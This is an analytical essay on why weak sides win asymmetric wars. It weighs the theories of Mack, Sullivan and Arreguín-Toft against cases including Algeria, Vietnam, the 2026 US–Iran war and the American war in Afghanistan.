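It is also hard to argue that France was unable to use brutality, since its army tortured prisoners and moved about two million villagers into camps. These methods worked militarily. Merom could answer that France had used even harsher methods when it conquered Algeria in the nineteenth century, burning crops and villages, and that a modern democracy could not have repeated them for long. That is probably true, but more violence would have had to continue indefinitely, because it was not making Algerians willing to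 live under French rule.

If Merom is right, dictatorships should find such wars easier, and they seem to. The Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968, while democracies gave up Algeria, Indonesia, Cyprus and Aden. But the Soviet Union won too quickly for the fighting to divide its leaders, so its victories do not test Mack's claim that long wars divide dictatorships too.

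Portugal is a better test because it was a dictatorship, and it had been fighting in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau for over a decade. Censorship can hide a war's toll from the public, but not from the officers fighting it. Mack noticed that Portugal's elite was already split between defenders of the empire and younger officials who wanted closer ties with Western Europe. In April 1974, after he had finished the main text of his article, army officers overthrew the government, and its successors gave up the colonies.

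Mack was less successful in predicting what would happen in Northern Ireland. In the same article, he wrote that the only questions left for Britain were when and how to withdraw. Britain kept troops on operations there until 2007, and Northern Ireland is still part of the United Kingdom. One reason may be that most of its population wanted to stay British, and Mack had argued that settlers who oppose independence act as a brake on withdrawal. The conflict also required far fewer troops than the 400,000 men France sent to Algeria.

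### Three objections to Mack

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) agrees that political divisions can force a strong state out of a war, but he doubts that unequal power explains those divisions. His own theory is about how the two sides' strategies interact.

His first objection is that strong states often act as if their survival were at stake when it is not. Before the South African War of 1899–1902, British leaders believed that the empire depended on India, that India depended on the sea route around the Cape, and that the Cape would be unsafe if two small Boer republics got their way. Leaders may also become more determined once fighting begins, even over something they had considered unimportant.

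A defender of Mack can reply that the government's beliefs are only part of the explanation. Mack says the outcome depends in the long run on what the war's opponents at home think is at stake and how much political strength they have. He also accepts that a strong state may have important interests short of survival. Soviet leaders feared that a successful revolt in Prague would spread to other satellite states and eventually to the Soviet Union.

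This reply saves the theory, but if a strong state's stake in a war can be either high or low, the gap in power no longer predicts its resolve. An analyst then has to measure resolve in some other way before the war ends, or no outcome could refute the theory. Baldwin made the same objection to blaming defeats on a lack of will.

Arreguín-Toft also points out that divisions at home take time to develop, and that unequal stakes do not explain why some asymmetric wars last for years while others end in weeks. Mack's answer is that weak sides survive by refusing to fight on the enemy's terms, usually through guerrilla warfare. But Arreguín-Toft notes that weak sides do not always use guerrilla warfare, and that some that do still lose quickly. Mack deliberately took the rebels' survival as given and asked how they went on to win. His theory is therefore about wars that have already become long,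 and a government cannot use it to predict whether its next war will be one of them.

The last objection is that weaker sides have won more often over time. In wars where one side was at least five times stronger, the weaker side won about 12 per cent of the time between 1800 and 1849 and about 55 per cent between 1950 and 1998. If unequal power produces unequal resolve, wars with the same imbalance of power should not have had such different results in the two periods.

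They could have changed, though, if more weak sides began to survive long enough for the stronger side's resolve to matter. The chance that a weak side wins is roughly:

P(win) = P(survives a long war) × P(the strong side gives up, if the war is long)

Weak sides could come to win far more often even if the difference in resolve between them and strong states stayed constant. Suppose, using invented figures, that strong states have always given up 60 per cent of long wars. If 20 per cent of weak sides survived long enough to fight a long war in the early nineteenth century, weak sides would have won 12 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent survived that long after 1950, weak sides would have won 54 per cent of the time.

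The weaker side may have become better at surviving for reasons such as the spread of nationalism, cheap modern rifles and Mao's writings on long wars. Outside pressure on the stronger side may also have grown. During the war in Indonesia, for example, the United States threatened to cut off Marshall Plan aid to the Netherlands unless the Dutch reached a settlement. Mack discusses such pressure but says that it depends on the period and that his theory cannot predict it. His defenders can therefore explain the trend only with causes other than unequal stakes.

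### Aims that need the other side to comply

Patricia Sullivan, a political scientist who studies military intervention, thinks the type of aim matters more. An army can achieve a brute-force aim, such as seizing an island or driving a government out of its capital, whatever its opponent decides. A coercive aim needs the opponent to comply. Force can make it more painful for a government to keep arming rebels abroad, or for villagers to refuse to report guerrillas to the police, but it cannot directly make them comply.

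A strong state can usually estimate what it will take to achieve a brute-force aim, because that depends mainly on the forces on each side. A coercive aim is harder to estimate because it depends on how much the other side will endure, and a government that wants to avoid an attack has good reason to exaggerate its endurance.

Suppose a government will spend at most 10 billion dollars on either of two aims. Seizing a port will cost 5, 6 or 7 billion, and making a neighbour change its policy will cost 1, 6 or 11 billion. In each case, the three costs are equally likely. Both aims cost 6 billion on average, so the government considers both worthwhile. It always gets the port, but it gives up on the neighbour one time in three, after spending 10 billion for nothing. It estimated the average cost correctly and was equally determined to achieve both aims.

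Sullivan tested the idea on military interventions by the United States, the Soviet Union and later Russia, China, Britain and France. Her project page, *Strategies and Tactics in Armed Conflict*, explains that the data cover 1946 to 2003 and record what the intervening state wanted, what it paid and whether it got it. Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan*, a summary of her research, gives these results from a 2008 article:

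| | Brute-force aims | Aims that depend on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the intervention | 15 months | 36 months |
| Main aim achieved | 75% | Under 50% |

A later article by Sullivan and Michael Koch covered 126 cases. According to World Politics Review's *Under the Influence*, great powers nearly always succeeded when they wanted to overthrow a government or protect an ally, but less than a third of the time when they wanted to impose a policy. The gap runs in the same direction as in the 2008 figures but is wider, so its size seems to depend on how a researcher groups the aims.

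University of Georgia's *power play* describes a statistical model that also accounts for allies and for whether the target was a state or a guerrilla group. The model gave the correct result in 80 per cent of 122 conflicts. It gave the United States a 93 per cent chance of success in the Gulf War of 1991, and the Soviet Union a 7 per cent chance in Afghanistan in 1979–88. The 80 per cent accuracy rate is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecaster who always predicted success for the strong side would also be right much of the time.

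RAND researchers, in a study excerpted in Small Wars Journal, found something similar for the United States alone. In 145 interventions between 1898 and 2016, the country achieved about 63 per cent of its political objectives, and it succeeded less often as its objectives became more ambitious.

The type of aim may not be what causes the failures. A state that cares a great deal about an outcome may be willing to invade, while one that cares less may bomb and hope for concessions. Low resolve would then lead a state both to choose a coercive aim and to give up on it, as Mack would expect. Aims also change during a war. If a state overthrows a government and then spends years trying to make the new one popular, whether the war counts as a success depends on which aim the researcher uses.

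Mack's and Sullivan's theories are more compatible than their disagreement suggests. Mack explains why a strong state sets a fairly low limit on the losses and spending it will accept, and Sullivan explains why some wars exceed that limit and others do not. In Algeria, France achieved its brute-force aim of keeping control of the territory but failed to get most Algerians to accept French rule. Without that acceptance, it would have had to keep paying for an army of 400,000.

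### The war against Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. SIPRI estimates that in 2024 the United States alone spent more than 120 times as much on its military as Iran did. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that the opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials and commanders. The strikes could succeed without their agreement.

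The Islamic Republic survived the strikes. This is a problem for Sullivan's distinction, which treats removing a regime as something force alone can do. The most likely explanation is that the means did not suit the aim. Aircraft and missiles can kill a ruler, but unless someone else takes over the ministries and the police, the surviving officials can appoint another. Calling an aim "brute-force" means only that enough force of the right kind could achieve it.

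President Trump had demanded Iran's unconditional surrender, which by definition required Iran to comply. Instead, 40 days of war ended in a negotiated settlement, as Stephen N R describes in *Trump demanded unconditional surrender. Iran forced a deal*. The two governments signed a memorandum on 17 June. The historian Max Boot writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Was It Worth It?* that it gave Iran sanctions relief, reconstruction money and the right to charge tolls in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. It left limits on Iran's nuclear programme to later talks. Boot thought that giving Iran these benefits first would reduce its incentive to compromise in those talks.

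Ending Iran's nuclear programme involves both kinds of aim. Bombs can wreck buildings and machines, as American bombs had already done at three Iranian sites in June 2025. But Iran did not let inspectors verify afterwards what had happened to some 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Unless it occupies the country, the United States needs Iran's cooperation to know that the programme has ended. Ben Ari (2026) reported in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that the issue was still unresolved after six months of war.

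Reopening the strait also depended largely on Iran's decisions. The United States could destroy Iranian ships and launchers, but Iran only had to hit enough tankers to frighten shipowners and their insurers, who have much less reason than a government to endure attacks. In early November a senior Iranian official, Mohsen Rezaei, said that the United States had not met Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait, according to International Business Times' *U.S.-Iran Negotiations Hit a Snag* (2026).

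In July, *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) said that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace. That looked less certain by the autumn. The United States was blockading Iran's ports, and in November it extended the effort to land transport, as CBS News' *Live Updates* reported. A blockade can stop cargo without anyone's consent, but it achieves its political purpose only if Iran's leaders decide to give way. Iran likewise needed the United States to agree to lift the blockade, so each side was trying to coerce the other.

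Mack's theory predicts that the United States will tire first, since Iran's rulers are fighting for their survival and American leaders are not. Some signs of this had appeared by August, when Ben Ari described the war as draining American weapons stocks and political support. But the United States had not withdrawn. In November Trump said that "we don't need a deal with Iran", according to CBS News. On 23 November ABC News reported that talks had stalled and both sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring. The war was then almost nine months old. Interventions in Sullivan's data that depended on compliance lasted four times as long on average.

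## Does the match between direct and indirect strategies decide asymmetric wars?

Strong states tend to give up long wars, so it matters why some wars against weak opponents last for years and others for weeks. Arreguín-Toft argues that a war's length depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. If they do, the side with more people and soldiers should win quickly. If they don't, the strong side struggles to use its advantage, and the political divisions that Mack described have time to develop. His data show a link between strategy and outcome, but most of the strong sides' defeats came in wars that his theory predicted they would win.

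### Four combinations of strategies

The direct approach is to fight to destroy the enemy's capacity to fight, and the indirect approach is to fight to destroy the enemy's will. Arreguín-Toft assumes that the strong side attacks and the weak side defends, and he gives each side one direct and one indirect strategy:

- Direct attack: the strong side tries to capture or destroy the enemy's forces, and so gain control of its cities and territory.
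- Barbarism: the strong side systematically violates the laws of war for a military or political purpose, above all by murdering, raping or torturing people who are not fighting. Concentration camps and the bombing of targets without military value also count.
- Direct defence: the weak side uses its forces to stop the attack. It may even strike first to cripple the attacker, as Japan did at Pearl Harbor.
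- Guerrilla warfare: the weak side organises part of its society to wear the attacker down while avoiding pitched battles.

| Strong side | Weak side | Expected winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Direct defence | Strong side, quickly | The two armies meet and the larger one prevails |
| Direct attack | Guerrilla warfare | Weak side | The attackers rarely find the guerrillas, and the civilians they kill by mistake bring in recruits |
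| Barbarism | Direct defence | Weak side | Bombing civilians takes time and tends to harden resistance, as in London in 1940 |
| Barbarism | Guerrilla warfare | Strong side | The guerrillas lose the people who feed, hide and inform them |

Delay hurts the strong side more because everyone expected it to win easily. When victory does not come, its leaders can send more troops, which raises the cost of the war, or do nothing and look incompetent. They may also turn to barbarism to save their own soldiers' lives, but this risks protests at home and intervention from abroad.

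Guerrilla warfare is hard on the side that wages it. Fighters need a refuge, such as mountains or a friendly neighbour's territory, and they leave their farms and families within the enemy's reach. After the British took the Boer capital of Bloemfontein in March 1900, the Boer commanders disagreed over whether to surrender. They chose to fight on as guerrillas partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. The British later held Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers lost. France had the terrain and popular support for a guerrilla war against the Germans in 1870, but surrendered instead when it was about to lose Paris.

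Arreguín-Toft claims that barbarism works against guerrillas, not that it is permissible. He calls it poor policy even on practical grounds, because a state that wins this way will have great trouble governing afterwards. Barbarism may therefore help a state turn battles into victory but ruin its chances of using that victory to achieve its political aim.

His example of military success is Russia's war against the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus, which began in 1830. Russian columns could not catch fighters who disappeared into the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually cut down the forests, brought up heavy artillery and destroyed the mountain strongholds by 1859. But this success does not fit his categories neatly, because felling a forest attacks the guerrillas' capacity to fight, which in his theory is the aim of the direct approach. For the same reason, Hartigan (2009), in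 *Why the Weak Win Wars*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, would usually class concentration camps as direct attack. The South African War would then count against the theory, because the strong side would have won with the opposite approach to its enemy's.

### What happened in 173 wars

To find asymmetric wars, Arreguín-Toft multiplied each side's population by the number of its soldiers, a measure that ignores wealth. He halved the strong side's result, because strong states have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which the halved figure was at least five times the weak side's. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its enemy just qualifies, since 3.2 × 3.2 is slightly more than 10, and half of that is slightly more than five.

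He then read the history of each war since 1800 and classified the strategies. He recorded barbarism only if the strong side systematically attacked civilians, used illegal weapons, or kept bombing after its own assessments cast serious doubt on the campaign. Stalemates and unfinished wars counted as losses for the strong side.

In the 2001 article, strong sides won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, and weak sides won 63 per cent of those with opposite approaches. Same-approach wars lasted 2.69 years on average and opposite-approach wars 4.86. Adrien Schu's review of Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book, written for the French defence ministry, reproduces percentages from which it is possible to work out the number of wars:

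| | Wars | Strong side won | Weak side won or drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 151 | 116 (77%) | 35 (23%) |
| Opposite approaches | 22 | 8 (36%) | 14 (64%) |
| Total | 173 | 124 (72%) | 49 (28%) |

The strong side failed in 23 per cent of same-approach wars and 64 per cent of opposite-approach wars, a gap too large to be a likely result of chance. But 35 of its 49 failures came in same-approach wars, where the theory expects it to win. Always picking the strong side would have predicted 124 of the 173 outcomes correctly, and following the theory would have predicted 130. Strategy seems to matter a great deal in opposite-approach wars, but there were too few of them to explain most of the strong side's failures.

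Many of the 35 wars were between regular armies. They include China's defeats by Britain and France in 1856–60 and by Japan in 1894–95, Russia's defeat by Japan in 1904–05, and the Arab states' defeat by Israel in 1967. China counts as the strong side because it had far more people and soldiers. A mismatch of strategies does not explain its defeats.

Arreguín-Toft's classification of some guerrilla wars is puzzling. The case list in his article classifies Vietnam, Algeria, French Indochina and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as same-approach wars, so four of the most famous guerrilla successes count against his theory. Yet he says in a footnote that he classified Vietnam as an opposite-approach war. If all four were reclassified that way, weak sides would have won 18 of 26 opposite-approach wars (69 per cent) and 31 of 147 same-approach wars (21 per cent). These results would fit the theory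 better, but the change would be hard to justify for Algeria and Afghanistan, where French and Soviet forces used a great deal of violence against civilians.

Wars in which strategies changed are also hard to classify. In 29 wars the sides changed strategy between phases, and Arreguín-Toft used only the last phase. In another 10, several combinations ran at once and he averaged them. He argues that this makes the test harder for his theory, because a strong state has more means to adapt and its early failures disappear from the record. When he counted each phase separately, weak sides did even better with opposite approaches, winning 78 per cent of the time. But a researcher deciding which of several combinations settled a war already knows who won, which may influence the decision. The results also depend on when the outcome is judged. Arreguín-Toft (2005) treated the American war in Afghanistan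 as one that the United States had won in a few months.

In a review of Arreguín-Toft's book, the political scientist Mark Souva objects that countries do not choose strategies at random. Geography, technology, the type of government and the leader's character all influence the choice. A weak side with mountains to hide in and a loyal population is more likely to choose guerrilla warfare, and those advantages might have helped it win whatever strategy it chose. The length of a war can also affect the strategy. An army that loses in six weeks has no time to organise a guerrilla campaign, so wars with guerrillas would tend to be longer even if guerrilla warfare did nothing to prolong them.

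Patricia Sullivan asks why a strong state with the means for either approach would choose the one that loses. Hartigan answers that a direct attack can be a reasonable opening move but is a poor choice once it has failed. He blames the habits of armed forces for the failure to change strategy, and thinks the American military favours direct attack far too much. Arreguín-Toft likewise notes that troops, equipment and training for one kind of war cannot simply be used for another. An army that has prepared for decades to fight tank battles in Europe cannot become a good counterinsurgency force in a few months.

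### Vietnam

In 1965 the United States had roughly ten times North Vietnam's population (about 194 million to 19 million) and ten times its military personnel (2.5 million to 256,000). Arreguín-Toft multiplies these two ratios, halves the result and includes allied troops to get a ratio of about 53 to 1. He divides the American war of 1965–73 into four contests that overlapped in time.

The United States bombed North Vietnam from March 1965 until shortly before the presidential election of November 1968. The campaign, Rolling Thunder, was meant to hurt the North until it stopped supporting the guerrillas in the South. The North defended itself directly, with fighter aircraft, radar and anti-aircraft missiles. Reports by the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, indicated that the destroyed targets had no military value. Arreguín-Toft classifies the campaign as barbarism because it continued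 to kill civilians after officials knew this. The bombing failed and made many North Vietnamese more willing to fight.

On the ground, American and North Vietnamese regular units fought pitched battles, such as the one in the Ia Drang valley in late 1965. The Americans won nearly all of them through firepower and mobility. North Vietnamese troops learned to get so close to the Americans that artillery and aircraft could not fire without endangering American soldiers, and their leaders shifted more of their effort to guerrilla warfare.

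The US Army relied on large search-and-destroy missions against the guerrillas. Its shells and bombs killed many villagers and turned others against the Americans. The US Marines had more success in the far north of South Vietnam, where they stationed platoons in villages alongside local militiamen and expanded the areas they patrolled until these met. But this worked slowly, and it showed that the South Vietnamese government could not protect its people.

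The Americans and their allies also tried to separate the guerrillas from the population. The Strategic Hamlets programme moved villagers into fortified settlements, but corrupt officials stole money and supplies, and many villagers began to support the guerrillas. The Phoenix programme, which targeted the guerrillas' leaders, did them serious damage. Arreguín-Toft classes both programmes as mild barbarism and counts this contest as an American win. He also suggests that Phoenix may have provoked the North into its disastrous Tet Offensive of January 1968. This is unlikely, because Phoenix began only at the end of 1967, when the North had already been planning the offensive for months.

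By Arreguín-Toft's scoring, the United States won the two contests in Vietnam in which the sides' approaches matched and lost the two in which they differed, as his theory predicts. Yet he also says that the United States had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969, four years before withdrawing. Schu argues in a review that this undermines the theory, because the result then depended on which side was willing to continue. The Soviet war in Afghanistan raises the same difficulty, since Soviet forces turned to barbarism and badly hurt many resistance groups but still withdrew.

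Arreguín-Toft can reply that the two lost contests prolonged the war until the American public turned against it, especially because three presidents had encouraged people to expect a quick victory. This is plausible for Vietnam, but the theory does not specify how much delay a public will accept. Hartigan retells a postwar exchange in which an American colonel, Harry Summers, told a North Vietnamese colonel named Tu that the North had never beaten the Americans on the battlefield, and Tu replied that this might be true but was "also irrelevant."

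### Why do weak sides win more often than they used to?

The share of asymmetric wars won by the weaker side rose from about 12 per cent to more than half, a rise Arreguín-Toft attributes to imitation. After the Second World War, the United States, the Soviet Union and their European allies copied the fast armoured warfare that had succeeded in Europe. Rebels in Algeria, Cuba, Malaya and elsewhere copied Mao's long guerrilla campaign in China. As a result, strong and weak sides more often used opposite approaches against each other.

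Wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches did become more common, rising from 6 per cent of wars in 1800–49 to 22 per cent in 1950–98. But the weak side's win rate is only about 40 percentage points higher in such wars, so the 16-point increase in their share should have raised its overall win rate by about 6 points (0.16 × 40). The actual rise was about 40 points, so most of it must have another cause. Weak sides also began to win more of the wars in which both sides used the same approach. Schu reports that they won 7 per cent of these in 1800–49 and 32 per cent in 1950–2003. He also asks why only the weak should have learned from other people's wars.

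Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, studied only insurgencies, to avoid mixing guerrilla wars with conventional ones. They collected 286 cases between 1800 and 2005 in which rebels used guerrilla warfare and at least 1,000 people died in battle. Great powers defeated the rebels in 81 per cent of cases before the First World War and 40 per cent afterwards. The success rate of other governments fell from 80 to 33 per cent. Mack's theory does not easily explain this second decline, since many of these governments were fighting for their own survival at home.

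Lyall and Wilson argue that mechanization, a rich country's usual way of converting money into battlefield strength, makes its army worse at finding guerrillas. Nineteenth-century armies had to get food and fodder from the people around them, often by force, and in the process learned who held power in each village and who might cooperate. A modern army brings its fuel and spare parts from abroad, lives on large bases and travels in vehicles. It has fewer infantry to talk to residents, so it knows less about who is a guerrilla. Its soldiers then punish the wrong people, and civilians have little reason to stay neutral if innocence doesn't protect them.

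To test this, they divided the number of soldiers in each army by its number of armoured vehicles. After 1917, the most mechanised armies, with 11 to 108 soldiers per vehicle, were about 50 per cent less likely to win than the least mechanised, with more than 834. The results also supported two rival explanations. Governments were 87 per cent less likely to win if the rebels had both foreign aid and a refuge in a neighbouring country, and foreign occupiers were 59 per cent less likely to win than other governments. Mountains made no clear difference. The margins of error are very wide, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. The estimated fall in the chance of winning ranges from 7 to 89 per cent for mechanisation, and its upper limit for foreign aid and refuge is 119 per cent, although a probability cannot fall by more than 100 per cent.

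Governments with higher scores on CINC, the index of national capability, were more likely to defeat insurgents before 1918, but not in the main comparison for later wars. Being an occupier had no measurable effect on a government's chance of victory before 1918 but greatly reduced it afterwards. Both results fit the spread of nationalism, which gave people more reason to resist foreign rule however wealthy the occupier was. But occupation is only a rough measure of nationalism, since people may also resist an occupier because it treats them badly.

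Later research casts doubt on the role of machines. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines*, found no relationship between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed between 1989 and 2016, although mechanised armies might be expected to kill more civilians if they cannot tell them from guerrillas. Ryan Van Wie and Jacob Walden compared American and British units that rotated through Iraq and concluded that the effect of an army's equipment depends on how its commanders use it. A mechanised unit can leave its vehicles and patrol on foot. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, rejects explanations based on the structure of armies or the motivation of rebels, and traces the decline to the history of colonial rule.

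Outside support and nationalism probably explain more of the trend than the match between strategies does. Both can help a weak side whichever approach it uses, which would explain why weak sides became more successful in same-approach wars. Arreguín-Toft checked for outside support and found that weak sides without it were still three times as likely to win when they used the opposite approach to the strong side as when they used the same one. This supports his claim about strategy, but it does not show that strategy caused the trend.

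### Does brutality defeat guerrillas?

Arreguín-Toft predicts that barbarism will usually beat guerrilla warfare. His published totals do not test this prediction separately, because they combine wars that pitted barbarism against guerrilla warfare with the much larger number in which two regular armies fought each other. Souva notes that the totals don't show how often barbarism or guerrilla warfare failed.

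RAND's *Paths to Victory* (2013), by Christopher Paul and colleagues, provides contrary evidence. It covers 71 insurgencies that began and ended after the Second World War. In the 59 that the researchers considered most useful for comparison, governments that concentrated almost entirely on destroying the insurgents won 32 per cent of the time. Those that also, or mainly, dealt with the reasons for the revolt won 73 per cent. The first approach includes more than barbarism, since a government can hunt guerrillas without attacking civilians. The study also found strong evidence against trying to crush a revolt through escalating repression.

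Reverse causation is a problem here too. A government may turn to massacres because it is already losing, and one that faces a weak revolt can make reforms more easily. Comparing places within one war avoids some of this problem. Jason Lyall (2009) matched Chechen villages shelled by Russian artillery with similar villages that were not shelled. Rebel attacks fell by 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin (2018) compared similar South Vietnamese hamlets that were more or less likely to be bombed because of how American planners rounded their security scores. Bombing increased the guerrillas' military and political activity. Dell and Querubin also found that the US Army's reliance on firepower probably led to more attacks than the Marines' approach did in neighbouring areas.

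Brutality can therefore suppress resistance in some places and strengthen it in others. Russia also had a local ally in Chechnya, the Kadyrov family, whose men knew the villages and could govern them after the shelling. The South Vietnamese government gave the Americans much less help of this kind.

Some governments have combined force with concessions. In Malaya, the British moved hundreds of thousands of villagers into guarded settlements but also promised independence, which removed one of the main reasons to join the revolt. Arreguín-Toft lists Malaya among eight wars in which conciliation affected the outcome, but he leaves such strategies out of his theory. Hartigan would count them as another way to attack the enemy's will.

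Jacqueline Hazelton is more sceptical of reform. In *Bullets Not Ballots* (excerpted in Army Times, 2021), she argues that governments beat insurgents through deals with rival elites and through force, including force that controls civilians, while broad reforms contribute little. She also stresses that even weak rebels are hard to beat. Britain needed twelve years to defeat a small, isolated and unpopular movement in Malaya. The United States spent twelve years and more than $4 billion helping El Salvador's government fight its rebels, but the government did not defeat them militarily.

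### Shipping, sanctions and drones

An essay published by the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences applies Arreguín-Toft's theory to recent conflicts. It treats sanctions and attacks on trade as indirect strategies, and argues that cheap drones let a weak side keep up such attacks for longer. The weak side only has to make a shipping route unreliable, as in the Strait of Hormuz, and the strong side then has to pay for patrols and escorts for as long as the threat lasts.

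The American campaign against the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, fits this description. From March to May 2025, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets at a reported cost of over a billion dollars. The campaign ended in a truce under which the Houthis stopped attacking American ships. They made no such promise about ships they linked to Israel, and in July they sank two cargo ships. Arreguín-Toft would expect this direct attack to fail to end an indirect campaign. But Sullivan would expect the same result, because safe shipping depended on the Houthis choosing to stop firing.

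The war between the United States and Iran in 2026 is harder for the theory to explain. Arreguín-Toft classes blockades, such as the American one, as an indirect attack, and Iran's threats to tankers were indirect too. The strong side should win fairly quickly when both sides use indirect strategies, but neither side had given way by late November. The Swedish essay predicts more and longer conflicts of this kind, the reverse of Arreguín-Toft's prediction. In his account, the strong side wins such wars by destroying the refuge and popular support that guerrillas need. A blockade makes a country poorer but can leave the government and its missile crews in place for a long time.

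## Why did the United States fail in Afghanistan between 2001 and 2021?

The United States drove the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled Afghanistan, from power within two months in 2001. It then fought them for almost twenty years, and they retook the country in August 2021 as the last American troops were leaving. The American economy was about a thousand times larger than Afghanistan's. Auditors recorded in unusual detail what happened to the money and equipment, so readers can trace the war's conversion losses step by step.

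Much of the record comes from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an audit office that Congress created in 2008 and closed in January 2026. Congress also set up the Afghanistan War Commission in 2021 to study the main decisions of the war. The commission's *Interim Report 2026* (2026) lists interviews with 307 people but contains no findings. The commission now has until August 2027 to finish.

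### What each side spent and lost

According to SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025), the United States spent 763 billion dollars on fighting the war and set aside another 144.7 billion for reconstruction, including almost 90 billion for the Afghan army and police. After inflation, the reconstruction money far exceeded the Marshall Plan, which helped rebuild 16 European countries after the Second World War. In 2021, Brown University's Costs of War project calculated a total of about 2.3 trillion dollars by including costs such as interest on war debt and care for veterans. At the peak, in 2010 and 2011, about 100,000 American troops served in Afghanistan alongside some 40,000 from allied countries.

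Estimates of the Taliban's strength are much rougher. In July 2021 President Biden spoke of "something like 75,000" fighters. United Nations monitors reported estimates of the Taliban's income ranging from $300 million to $1.6 billion a year, from drugs, mining, local taxes, extortion and foreign donors. American spending averaged about $45 billion a year, which was 28 to 150 times the Taliban's estimated income but less than a third of one per cent of American output.

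Most of the people killed were Afghans. In the table, the figure for American service members comes from SIGAR, and the others are Costs of War estimates.

| Group | Deaths, 2001–21 |
|---|---|
| Afghan soldiers and police | about 69,000 |
| Taliban and other insurgents | about 53,000 |
| Afghan civilians | about 46,000 |
| Contractors working for the United States | about 3,900 |
| American service members | more than 2,450 |
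| Other allied troops | about 1,100 |

### From quick victory to collapse

In October 2001 the United States set out to destroy al-Qaeda, which had carried out the attacks of 11 September, and to remove the Taliban, who had refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden. It used air strikes, small teams of special forces and CIA officers, and Afghan militias that were already fighting the Taliban. Kabul fell in November and Kandahar, the Taliban's home base, in December. Bin Laden escaped to Pakistan. A conference in Bonn chose an interim government under Hamid Karzai without inviting the Taliban, and the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, ruled out a surrender deal that would have let the Taliban's leader live freely in Kandahar.

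The aim then grew much faster than the means. By April 2002 President Bush was calling for a Marshall Plan for Afghanistan, and the United States soon aimed to build a democratic government, modern courts and a national army. It had only about 10,000 troops there in 2003, and the invasion of Iraq that year took away drones, special forces and the regular army units that had been training Afghan soldiers. The Taliban regrouped in Pakistan and by 2006 were fighting large battles in southern Afghanistan.

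Starting in 2009, President Obama sent a surge of troops to reverse the Taliban's gains and give the Afghan forces time to grow to 352,000. He also announced that withdrawals would begin in mid-2011. American and British troops pushed the Taliban out of much of Helmand and Kandahar, but its leaders survived in Pakistan, and Afghan units often could not hold the captured territory.

NATO ended its combat mission in 2014 and left the fighting to Afghan forces, supported by foreign advisers and air power. Within nine months the Taliban had captured Kunduz, the first provincial capital to fall since 2001, and an entire army corps had collapsed in Helmand. The United States responded with more air strikes, which reached 7,423 in 2019 according to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023). The strikes slowed the Taliban, but President Ashraf Ghani said in January 2019 that more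 than 45,000 members of the Afghan forces had died since he took office in 2014.

By February 2020, the United States wanted to leave Afghanistan. In the Doha agreement, signed that month, it promised to withdraw all its troops and contractors by 1 May 2021. The Taliban promised to prevent attacks from Afghan soil on the United States and its allies, and to begin talks with the Afghan government. The Afghan government took no part in the negotiations, but the United States pressed it to exchange 5,000 Taliban prisoners for 1,000 of its own people held by the Taliban. Many of the 5,000 went back to fighting. American air strikes fell from about 620 a month in 2019 to fewer than 100 a month after the agreement, while Taliban attacks increased.

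In April 2021 President Biden announced that the withdrawal would go ahead, with a later deadline and no further conditions. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August. The Taliban took 33 of the 34 provinces within ten days, many of them through negotiated surrenders, and Ghani fled on 15 August. One army corps, in Helmand, kept fighting for two days after he left.

It is hard to say when a war like the one in Afghanistan was won or lost. According to the description of Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book, his theory explains how the United States won there in a few months while the Soviet Union lost after a decade. If the American war ended in 2002, it supports his claim that strong states win quickly when both sides fight directly, but if it ended in 2021, the United States lost a long guerrilla war.

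His judgment was common. Ronald Neumann, a former ambassador to Afghanistan, told SIGAR that in 2002 "the war looked won" because the Taliban had more or less dissolved. But they had signed no settlement, their leaders were alive across the border, and their defeat in open battle gave them a strong reason to turn to guerrilla warfare. Researchers could reduce the risk of mistaking an early win for a lasting one by recording both who won the fighting and whether the winner's aim was still secure five years later. In Afghanistan, five years would have been long enough to show that the victory was in doubt.

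### Losses between the budget and the battlefield

A country can use only so much aid, and SIGAR cites a common estimate that puts the limit between 15 and 45 per cent of GDP. In the 2010 financial year Congress provided $16.6 billion for reconstruction, slightly more than Afghanistan's GDP. Much of that paid for equipment and foreign contractors and never entered the local economy, but the rest was far more than Afghan ministries or American officials could supervise. American commanders had a fund for small local projects, and their superiors often judged them by how much of it they spent.

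Ordinary waste contributed less to the failure than spending on roads, clinics and army units that Afghans could not afford to maintain, and on projects that did not make anyone more loyal to the government. SIGAR identified 26 to 29 billion dollars of waste, fraud and abuse, just under a fifth of all the reconstruction money. It could not examine everything, so the true figure is probably higher. But even if it were twice as high, most of the money would have gone where Congress intended.

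Corruption gave people reasons to oppose the government. Early in the war, the United States relied on regional strongmen, some of whom used American forces against personal rivals. Nick Carter, a British general who served in Kandahar, said that the governor, Gul Agha Sherzai, had passed off his enemies as Taliban, and that the resulting attacks drove people towards the insurgency. Kabul Bank, which handled the salaries of soldiers and police, lost about 982 million dollars to fraudulent loans whose beneficiaries included brothers of President Hamid Karzai and the vice-president. When Afghan investigators arrested a presidential aide for bribery in 2010, Karzai had him released within hours. The *New York Times* reported that the CIA was paying the aide.

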